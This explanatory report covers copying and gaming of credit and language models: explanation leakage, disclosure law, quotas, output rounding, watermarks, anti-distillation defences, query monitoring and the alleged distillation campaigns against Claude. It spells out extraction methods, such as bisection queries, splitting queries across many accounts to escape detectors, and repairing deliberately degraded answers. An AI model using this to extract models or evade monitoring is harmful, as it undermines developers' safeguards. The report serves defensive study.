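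The result is reassuring for lenders that give applicants a short list of the factors that mattered most, because such a list resembles the ranking. The result doesn't cover counterfactuals. It also doesn't cover exact attributions, which can reveal the weights of a linear model.

Oksuz and colleagues argue that an explanation's risk should be tested the way *Cutpurse* tested it, by comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation. They warn against ranking methods across papers because studies often differ in the attacker's data, the type of surrogate, the query strategy and the precision of the answers all at once. The 10 gradient queries for the digit network, the 1,000 counterfactual queries for the census data and the 148 for the largest COMPAS forest came from different models and measured different kinds of success, so they don't show that gradients are the most dangerous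 explanation for a lender to give.

### What lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives an applicant the right to a statement of the specific reasons if a lender refuses her credit. The lender must normally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either include the reasons or tell her how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. But according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

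Under one method the commentary accepts, the lender compares the refused applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then lists the factors on which she fell furthest short. The attribution example above makes the same comparison, so her notice would name her income and recent enquiries, but not the figures −1.0 and −0.3. A copier would learn that both inputs matter but almost nothing about their weights. The applicant wouldn't learn much either. The notice would leave out her debt ratio because it was better than the reference borrower's, even though reducing it to 18.75% would have got her the loan.

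The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information even suggested that her credit was very good.

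An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that CK needed the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the firm would also have to list other scores it had produced with the same rule over about a year. This would have been enough to copy the relevant part of the model.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not meet that requirement. It added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and therefore one of the forms most useful to copiers, although a person who asks about her own file gets far fewer answers than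 an attacker with a query interface.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The Court ruled that a firm which believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that no country can settle the question in advance, as Austria had by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

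### The case for secrecy

Trade secrecy is meant to stop competitors from copying a model. Decision-makers also argue for secrecy to prevent gaming. A model usually relies on proxies for the quality it is meant to measure, such as a debt ratio for the likelihood of repayment, and people who know the proxies can game them. The decision-maker then has to accept more mistakes or pay for more checks. Supporters often cite tax audits and airport security, where publishing the criteria would help the people the system is meant to catch.

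Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming in far fewer cases than decision-makers claim. Harmful gaming requires a proxy that is only loosely tied to the quality the model is trying to measure, people who can change that proxy without too much effort or expense, and changes that lead to wrong decisions. Many proxies don't meet all three conditions. People can rarely alter the data a model receives, so they usually have to change their behaviour, and a complicated model makes it hard to know which behaviour to change. Some changes are also real improvements, or correct for a mistake in the model.

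In the loan model, the debt ratio is the main target for gaming, because applicants can't easily fake the other two figures, income and enquiries. The lender could therefore publish how it treats those two at little risk. Cofone and Strandburg similarly say that disclosure in general is not all-or-nothing.

Some evidence on real behaviour goes against Cofone and Strandburg. Job applicants can alter the data directly because they write the documents that screening models read, and the phone owners in the Kenyan experiment changed their behaviour once they saw the formula. Complexity also protects less against a broker who has a surrogate model. But in the Kenyan experiment, the robust rule lost much less accuracy than the ordinary one when the researchers published them. This supports another of Cofone and Strandburg's arguments, that decision-makers can often build a model that is harder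 to game instead of hiding one that is easy to game.

Decision-makers may prefer secrecy for reasons of their own. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that warnings about gaming can hide bias, inefficiency or a lack of effort. They propose that large differences in results between social groups, or errors that fall mostly in one direction, should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut. This would put the burden of proof on the party that knows the model. But it would be hard to apply to lending, because a lender doesn't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, and so can't identify most of its wrongful refusals.

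### When a hidden rule hurts the decision-maker

Secrecy doesn't stop people from responding to a rule. It makes them respond to a guess, which can be worse for the decision-maker. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the lender's rule and f̂ is the rule applicants believe the lender uses, which they might infer from their friends' results. The first term is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to f̂, and the second is its error rate when they respond to f. If the difference is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing f.

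Small errors in the guess can have large effects because people who change their inputs usually make the easiest change that passes, so they cluster at the threshold. Suppose again that all applicants have enough debt to hide, and take the lender that raised its threshold to 2.0 to allow for hidden debt.

| Bar that applicants believe in | Starting scores of those who pay to reach it | Creditworthy applicants refused |
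|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (correct) | 0 to 2.0 | None |
| 1.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | Everyone who starts between 0 and 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 | Those who start between 0 and 0.1 |

If applicants guess 1.9, they misjudge only the few people whose scores lie between 1.9 and 2.0. But everyone who hides debt to reach 1.9 does so for nothing, and the lender refuses all the good borrowers its higher bar was designed to let through. Real applicants who knew they were guessing would probably aim a little higher to be safe, which would reduce the damage but require them to hide more debt.

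The price of opacity can also be negative. If the lender had left its bar at 0 and applicants believed it was −0.1, the bad risks would fall just short and the lender would correctly refuse them. Secrecy is therefore most likely to backfire on a lender that has already made its rule stricter to allow for gaming. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues also found that the price of opacity could be substantial, and that secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

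*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that keeps updating its rule. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, as students might rely on previous years' admission cutoffs. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1−γ) in some settings (10 if γ is 0.9) and, in others, by the largest number of different original files that people could make look identical.

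People who respond to an outdated rule may change their inputs even when this can't help them. The decision-maker sees only the altered files, so it learns less from each mistake. Hutton and colleagues make the related point that randomly drawn rules work better when the decision-maker announces the draw.

These limits apply to the hardest possible sequence of applicants and assume that some available rule would make no mistakes. The comparison is between publishing a rule now and publishing it late. A rule that outsiders never learn could perform better, but the earlier results on extraction suggest that few widely used rules stay secret.

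### Compromises between secrecy and disclosure

The choice is rarely between publishing the whole formula and saying nothing. The refused applicant might receive any of the following:

| Compromise | What she learns | What a copier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons without thresholds | Her income and enquiries counted against her | The names of some inputs |
| One explanation per real application | An income of $58,000 would have been enough | One exact point on the approval line |
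| Coarse detail | An income of $60,000 would be enough | A point known to within $5,000 |
| Delayed detail | The rule the lender used last year | A full copy of an old rule |
| Full access for auditors only | Nothing about her own case | Nothing, unless an auditor leaks it |

If a lender tells an applicant anything, it reveals the least by giving reasons without thresholds. She can then notice that the lender has recorded an enquiry she never made, but she can't plan how to qualify. She may try to guess the thresholds, with the risks that Ghalme and colleagues describe.

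Limiting explanations to real applications denies copiers the interface that the tree attack needs. This probably protects a large ensemble well, but it protects a short formula poorly, because a broker could recover the whole approval line from two clients' letters if each gave the nearest counterfactual across several inputs. A lender with a simple model would do better to give counterfactuals that change only one input, and to choose an input the applicant can improve. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that an attack that needs few queries can look like normal use.

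A lender can give applicants usable advice and reveal little to copiers by rounding income thresholds up, for example to the next $5,000. An applicant told to reach $60,000 will then qualify at that income if nothing else changes, and a copier learns only about as much as from six yes-or-no queries. If the lender rounded down to $55,000, applicants who followed its advice would fall just short. Random noise carries the same risk and may not deter copiers anyway. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, slightly altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

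Publishing detailed rules after a delay helps researchers and journalists check past decisions. It is harder to justify as protection against gaming, because applicants will treat last year's rule as a guide to this year's. Shao and colleagues analyse this situation. A lender that plans to publish its old rules should either change them very little or say clearly what has changed.

Giving auditors full access lets someone independent test the model without revealing its details to applicants or competitors. The Court of Justice uses a similar arrangement for trade secrets, and officials at data protection authorities have a legal duty of confidentiality. But auditors look for patterns across thousands of cases and are unlikely to discover that one applicant's file contains another person's debt. Their access therefore can't replace an explanation to the applicant.

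## Limits on who may query, what goes in and what comes out

A lender can restrict what outsiders learn by setting limits when someone opens an account, when figures enter the model, and when the answer goes out. These limits make copying and gaming harder but not impossible, and honest applicants and customers usually bear some of the burden.

### Accounts and quotas

A quota caps the number of queries an account can make in a given period. If each account may make Q queries, an attacker who controls K accounts can make K × Q. A quota therefore limits an attacker's total queries only if the system also limits how many accounts one person can open.

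Many online services check only that a new user can receive a code by text message. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) describes a study of a year's prices from four vendors of throwaway phone numbers that can receive these codes, which typically cost less than 30 US cents each. The University of Cambridge now tracks these prices daily for more than 500 social media and commercial platforms.

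The table shows what an attacker would pay if a lender relied on the same check and allowed ten queries per account. The query counts come from the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Target | Queries | Accounts needed | Phone numbers at 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, probabilities | 41 | 5 | $1.50 |
| Logistic regression, decisions only | 827 | 83 | $24.90 |
| Credit tree, decision and confidence | 1,722 | 173 | $51.90 |
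| Small neural network, decisions only | 108,200 | 10,820 | $3,246 |

Running nearly 11,000 accounts undetected is probably harder than paying for them, but gaming can be profitable with far fewer. At these prices, the fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to take $30,000 from a digital lender could have verified 30 accounts for $9.

A lender can match each applicant to an identity document and a credit file and allow one account per person, so that every extra account requires another person's identity. This is more reliable against a lone copier than against a broker, who can use real clients' identities, or a fraudster with stolen documents. It also shuts out some honest applicants, such as people who have no passport or whose address doesn't match their file. Experts interviewed for a report published by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said that verification checks can greatly reduce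 unauthorised access to accounts but may add friction for legitimate users.

The right quota depends on the customer. Someone choosing a loan may want quotes for a few different amounts, so five a month might be enough. At that rate, the 36 yes-or-no queries in the bisection example would take one person eight months. But an honest customer who wanted a sixth quote in a month would also have to wait.

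Quotas are much less effective against business customers, whose normal use already involves enough queries to copy many models. An attacker can also stay within ordinary limits by spreading queries across accounts. The campaign against Anthropic's Claude models averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

### Staff and software with access to the model

Employees and connected software also send queries, often with fewer restrictions than applicants. Under the principle of least privilege, each gets only the access its task requires. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break access down into who has it, which parts of a model they can reach, and what they can do with those parts. The lender's website, for example, only needs to send a customer's figures and receive a decision. If its login also gave access to probabilities, anyone who stole it could recover the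 loan formula with four queries.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied what happened when staff could query a model freely. A large European bank used a model to decide on consumer loans entirely from data such as customers' incomes and debts, which loan officers typed in. An officer couldn't overrule a refusal but could change any figure and run the model again. Officers' bonuses, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid. The officers ran the model 442,255 times on 242,011 applications.

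In one case, a customer who earned €1,900 a month and had €23,000 of debts asked for €4,000, and the model rejected the application. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the model approved the loan. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the model rejected it again. The officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Loan officers made more attempts when the first one failed, especially if it had failed narrowly. When the bank tightened its cutoff in January 2009, the jump in extra attempts moved to the new cutoff. Some of the changes were probably honest corrections, but an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10% to 15% higher default rate, after controlling for differences between loans, customers and officers. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models,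 and Default Rates* (2020), describes the manipulation as widespread.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application, and the earlier attempts were stored only in a risk management system that the bank rarely used. A lender could prevent some of this by recording every attempt where managers will see it, and by having a second employee approve any change that turns a refusal into an approval. The second check would delay loans for customers who were refused only because an officer mistyped their details.

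Least privilege can also be applied too strictly. Kembery and colleagues, who write about general-purpose AI, warn that needlessly tight restrictions can hinder safety research and useful applications. An auditor with only a loan officer's access to a credit model could not test it properly, so auditors need larger quotas and more detailed answers.

### Checking what goes in

In the European bank's data, loans defaulted more often when officers had lowered a customer's recorded costs or debts between attempts. Berg and colleagues consider these figures easier to manipulate than income or assets. Officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate with each loan, but the bank checked only a random sample, and only after paying out the money.

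A lender can get each figure from its source instead of from the applicant, for example income from payroll records and debts from a credit bureau. An applicant who earns $40,000 can then no longer enter $58,000. However, people who are self-employed or have recently moved to the country may have no such records, and an applicant may struggle to correct a mistake in a file that someone else keeps.

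Data from the source can also be accurate but misleading. If the refused applicant borrows from her brother to clear a credit card for a month, the bureau correctly reports a debt ratio of 18%. The lender could use a six-month average instead. One month at 18% and five at 30% average 28%, above the 18.75% she needs, so she would have to keep her brother's money for the whole six months. But someone who paid off the same debt for good would also have to wait six months for the loan.

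Rejecting impossible or incomplete applications slows some attacks. Tramèr and colleagues needed 29,609 queries to copy a 318-leaf decision tree trained on tax data when they could leave inputs blank, and 101,057 when they had to fill in every one. For a spam-detection tree, filling in every input nearly doubled the number of queries and made the copy worse. Such a rule does little to protect the loan formula, because any four sufficiently different and realistic applications reveal it. The rule would also require honest applicants to find any missing figures before applying.

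The lender could also refuse to rescore an application that differs from the last one only in a figure the applicant supplied herself, and repeat its earlier answer until she sends new evidence. The copier in the bisection example changes only her income, so she would get the same refusal every time. An applicant who mistyped her income would need to send a payslip to correct it. In the study of the bank's officers, 45% of attempts led to another, so this burden could fall on many people if applicants make mistakes as often as the officers changed their entries. Employers that screen résumés with language models can control inputs in other ways, such as giving the model only the visible text.

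### Giving less away in the answer

Returning only "approve" or "refuse" removes the information that made the loan formula easy to copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding this information increased the number of queries needed 50-fold for logistic regressions and about 100-fold for similar models that choose among several labels. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many language model developers have similarly restricted access to the probabilities of individual words because of the risk of extraction.

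Applicants lose little if they see only a decision, but a business customer may lose more. For example, a lender that rents a credit model and sets interest rates by risk needs to know how likely each borrower is to repay.

The developer could round the probabilities instead. The table shows how this affects a copier who makes four queries to the loan model. In the first, second and last rows, she uses the earlier attack's inputs of 0 and 1. In the third row, she raises income to $40,000, the debt ratio to 30% and enquiries to four. The last column shows the income that the refused applicant would need according to each copy.

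| Answers | Income weight | Debt weight | Enquiry weight | Constant | Income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.30 | $58,000 |
| Two decimals | 0.52 | −0.77 | −0.36 | 0.28 | $53,200 |
| Two decimals, queries further apart | 0.51 | −0.79 | −0.40 | 0.28 | $57,000 |
| One decimal | 0.44 | −0.81 | −0.41 | 0.41 | $64,200 |

Rounding the model's outputs to two decimals leaves the copied weights close to the true ones, but an applicant who trusted the copy and reported $53,200 would fall $4,800 short. The copier can remove most of this error without extra queries by choosing inputs that are further apart, because the same rounding then matters less. Rounding to one decimal makes the copy less accurate, but it also hurts honest business customers. Borrowers with repayment probabilities of 0.86 and 0.94 would both appear as 0.9, although the first group is more than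 twice as likely to default.

Experiments on other models also suggest that moderate rounding offers little protection. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked models with several labels, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but the attack still did far better than one that saw only labels. Rounding to three or four decimals made most of their classification trees harder to copy, because more leaves then shared the same confidence value. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding a neural network's answers to two decimals raised the copies' best accuracy by 0.55% on average, and attacks still succeeded with one decimal.

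The copier can average away random noise. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each probability. If the copier sends the same application 100 times and averages the answers, the typical error falls to 0.005, about the same as the largest error from rounding to two decimals. The lender could use a secret key to return the same noise whenever someone repeats an application, but the copier could then change the income slightly each time and average the answers.

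If the noise affects the decision, the lender also treats applicants unfairly. An applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.54 should get the loan, but the lender would refuse her about 21% of the time. If the noise affects only the published probability, the decisions still reveal the exact approval line.

Noise added for differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. This protects the training data but not necessarily the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless model that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero. It reveals nothing about anyone in the data, but a copier can still recover its weights.

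Delaying answers slows attacks in which each query depends on the last answer. If the lender replied overnight, the three searches in the bisection example would take 11 nights even if the copier ran them side by side. If the lender returned probabilities, she could send all four queries on the first day and have the formula the next morning. Delay also harms honest people who need money quickly, such as benefit claimants who ask for an advance, and it is impossible for a fraud model that must approve a card payment within seconds.

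### Watermarks and fingerprints

Developers can also try to prove afterwards that someone copied a model. One way is to use a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's answers. In a common design for language models, a secret key marks some of the possible next words as favoured, and the model picks those slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If a surrogate trained on the answers also overuses them, the developer has evidence of copying.

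A fingerprint can work without changing the original model's answers. The developer asks a suspect model a set of test questions and checks whether it agrees with the original more often than an independent model would.

Neither technique prevents copying, and both require the developer to find and query the suspect model. This may be impossible if a rival lender uses the copy only internally. Watermarks are also a poor fit for models that return only a decision, because a yes or no has no wording in which to hide a pattern. The original lender would have to make its model give wrong answers to some secret inputs, and a real applicant's file could match one of them.

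A fingerprint avoids this drawback. The lender could choose 100 borderline applications on which independently built models agree with its own about half the time. If a rival's model agreed on 90 of them, this would be very unlikely to happen by chance, though similar training data might plausibly explain it.

In the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three watermarks and a fingerprint on a language model with 72 billion parameters. They made three surrogates by copying the model in different ways, using 1,000 queries each time. One watermark left essentially no trace in any surrogate. The detector for another gave a result in one surrogate that should arise by chance only about once in 40 million tests, but it gave practically the same result for a surrogate trained on answers without the watermark, so the watermark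 couldn't have caused it. A developer who relied on this detector might accuse someone of copying on worthless evidence. The third watermark strengthened its detection signal in two surrogates and weakened it in the other.

The fingerprint had 508 multiple-choice questions. The three surrogates chose the same answer as the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of them, while four models not copied from the original agreed with it on 28% to 71%. The model with 71% was a smaller member of the same family as the original, which may explain the agreement. But a model from a different developer agreed on 36%, a higher rate than two of the three surrogates.

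Copiers can also paraphrase the answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. In a separate experiment, translation weakened one watermark's faint signal but also reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

### Answers that make poor training data

Anti-distillation defences alter a language model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but are bad for training a surrogate model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a successful defence as one that reduces the surrogate's accuracy by more than a chosen margin δ while reducing the original model's accuracy by no more than a small margin ε.

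In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured both effects for nine versions of simple defences, using 10,000 questions to train each surrogate. The table shows scores on mathematics problems for some of these versions.

| Change to the answers | Surrogate's score | Original's score for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
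| Length limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

The first three changes hurt honest users more than the copier. Only removing the reasoning hurt the surrogate badly, but it also made the original nearly useless for mathematics. It also failed to protect programming, where the surrogate's score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%.

The original's score of 12.6% is odd, because hiding the reasoning behind a correct answer shouldn't make the answer wrong. The software that removed the reasoning may also have damaged many of the answers. If so, the experiment doesn't show how well hiding the reasoning alone would work.

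Liu and colleagues tested three more sophisticated defences. Antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which words would make a surrogate worse, and picks those words more often. DOGe retrains part of the original model with a similar aim. Trace rewriting edits each answer before the user sees it. The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy on six tests.

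| How the copier trained the surrogate | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the answers to a fixed set of questions | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| On the answers to generated and follow-up questions | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| To prefer the original's answers to its own | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The defences reduced the surrogate's accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and in two cases accuracy was slightly higher with a defence than without one. DOGe also made the second surrogate's answers more like the original's, raising a similarity score from 0.142 to 0.180, where 1 means identical. The gains in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer using either defence would have had no protection from that attack.

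A determined copier could probably do better. Libon and colleagues note that earlier tests of these defences assumed a copier who asked each question once and trained on the answers unchanged. When they cleaned up the altered answers and asked again whenever an answer was wrong, they recovered much of the accuracy that antidistillation sampling was supposed to remove. Honest users who need a correct answer also have to ask again when the defence spoils one, so a quota that allows for this gives the copier extra queries too.

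Anti-distillation may be even less useful for decision models. *JudgeStealer* (2026) copied language models that judge answers, for example by scoring one or choosing the better of two. A CV-screening model does a similar job. With one small model, a defence similar to DOGe reduced the measured accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that a score or a choice contains very little text to alter.

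Some defences spare most honest users by altering answers only for suspected copiers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a way to shift a model's writing style while it answers, for example by adding jargon, digressions or false starts that the model later corrects. The final answers mostly remain correct, and the method needs little extra computing. But it depends on a separate detector to identify copiers, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the developer already has. They also intend the change to be secret, so that copiers waste money on bad data. An auditor or customer flagged by mistake would therefore receive deliberately confusing answers without knowing why.

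### Linking the answers that different accounts receive

Diao and colleagues propose a defence that leaves each account's answers as good as before. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and this variety helps copiers. Their method, lossless anti-distillation sampling, groups questions by topic. It uses one set of random numbers for every account's first question on a topic, another for every account's second, and so on. A person with one account sees normal variation, but someone who asks similar questions through many accounts gets similar answers.

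In the simplest version, which ignores topics, 50 accounts with 200 queries each would all receive the same 200 answers, so the copier would learn no more than from one account. In theory, the gap between the surrogate's errors on the collected data and on new data would be about seven times as large as with 10,000 different answers.

The full version was less drastic in experiments. Diao and colleagues prepared ten wordings of each question and had similar questions share random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in grouping them.

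| Test | Surrogate | Before copying | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

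Linking the answers reduced the benefit of copying by 19% to 44%, but every surrogate still improved a great deal. A copier who worked out the topic groups could send similar questions through one account, or reword them so they fell into different groups. The method is also less effective against someone who copies a model's abilities across many topics. Honest organisations that use many accounts, such as universities running large evaluations, would receive less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access without linked answers.

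The method doesn't help with a model like the loan formula, which always gives the same answer to the same application. The method could help if a language model wrote the reasons for each refusal, or if the lender added noise to its probabilities. If the lender gave every account the same noise for similar applications, a copier couldn't average the noise out by opening more accounts.

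## Watching queries and outcomes for copying and gaming

Monitoring means searching records of queries and outcomes for signs of copying or gaming. An attacker who stays within every quota still leaves a record of queries, and applicants who game a model leave traces in the figures they submit and the loans they fail to repay. Monitoring can catch some of what preventive limits let through, but an alert is rarely strong evidence on its own, because honest customers produce most of the same patterns.

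### What to record

For each query, a lender needs to record the time, the account, the inputs, the model version and the full answer, including any explanation. To link accounts, it also needs the device, network address and bank details behind each one. Abandoned quotes and overwritten attempts matter as much as final applications, because they can reveal manipulation like that of the European bank's loan officers. The lender later adds outcomes, such as whether an employee overrode the model and whether the borrower repaid.

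The log also needs protection. It contains the financial details of everyone who has asked for a quote, and anyone who stole it could train a surrogate on thousands of the model's outputs for real applications.

### Telling a copier from a customer

Many copying methods produce queries that look odd as a group. In the bisection example, the copier starts with incomes of $40,000 and $100,000, then keeps halving the gap:

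| Query | Income tried | Answer | Distance from the nearest earlier query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $70,000 | Approve | $30,000 |
| 4 | $55,000 | Refuse | $15,000 |
| 5 | $62,500 | Approve | $7,500 |
| 6 | $58,750 | Approve | $3,750 |
| 7 | $56,875 | Refuse | $1,875 |

Unrelated customers would almost never produce distances that halve each time. PRADA, a detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described in 2018, uses a similar principle. It compares each new query with the account's earlier queries that received the same answer, and records the distance to the nearest one. In ordinary use of an image classifier, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers often make new queries by altering old ones in fixed steps, which distorts the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances fit a bell curve too poorly. In the researchers' tests, it caught every extraction attack known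 at the time without a false alarm.

Those tests used pictures, and loan applications may not produce such a regular curve, because many people enter round figures and some inputs have only a few possible values. A lender would have to learn what normal use looks like from its own customers. It could also look for queries that cluster near the approval line, change one input at a time or describe implausible people. But a customer who wants to know how much she can borrow may also search by bisection, trying $10,000, then $20,000, then $15,000.

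Detectors like PRADA need enough queries to form a distribution. A copier who sees probabilities can recover the loan formula with only four queries, so she would finish before the detector had enough to test. A copier who knows what a detector measures can also make her queries look more ordinary, though she will usually learn less from each one.

### Why many accounts weaken detection

Suppose 10% of ordinary customers' queries fall close to the approval line, compared with 50% of queries from someone trying to copy the model. The copier wants 200 answers and can split her queries among any number of accounts.

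| Copier's accounts | Queries per account | Expected near the line, ordinary customer | Expected near the line, copier's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A copier who makes all her queries from one account is unmistakable. She still stands out if she splits them across ten accounts, because an ordinary customer who makes 20 queries has only about a 1 in 140,000 chance of putting ten or more near the line. If she uses 100 accounts, with two queries each, the test is almost useless. Flagging everyone whose two queries both fall near the line would catch about 25 of her accounts, along with about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest customers.

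The 200 queries taken together are as suspicious as before, but the lender has to work out which accounts belong together. To do that, it needs evidence from outside the queries, such as a shared bank account or logins that always come within seconds of each other.

### The campaigns against general-purpose models

Language model developers have published far more about detecting copiers than lenders or insurers have. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of the copying campaign mentioned earlier, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

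Few of the individual requests looked harmful. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many honest customers might. Anthropic says it recognised the campaign because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query.

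Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

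Later accusations involved more traffic. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had made over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven kinds of misuse. According to unwire.hk's Chinese-language summary, *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), the report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day.

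Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how ordinary some of the accounts could have looked:

| Accused, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| People linked to Alibaba, over 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Moonshot, over 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56, or 6 a day |
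| Z.AI, over 17 days | 3.4 million | 273 | 12,500, or 730 a day |

A programmer could easily send six or 26 requests a day. Only the last row has an average high enough for a simple volume limit to catch, although the other averages may include a few very busy accounts.

Some copying leaves no suspicious traffic. unwire.hk reports that Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying records of Claude conversations from data suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such purchases are much harder to stop, because the people who held the conversations were legitimate users.

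### The government advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the FBI endorsed the companies' accusations jointly with two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

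The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. They also recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare records, since the firms allegedly spread their queries across all three. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that large businesses can generate some of the same signals, so volume alone doesn't establish that anyone is copying a model. This caution applies to every figure in the table above.

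China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies. Other critics accuse the American developers of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay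 $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books used to train Claude.

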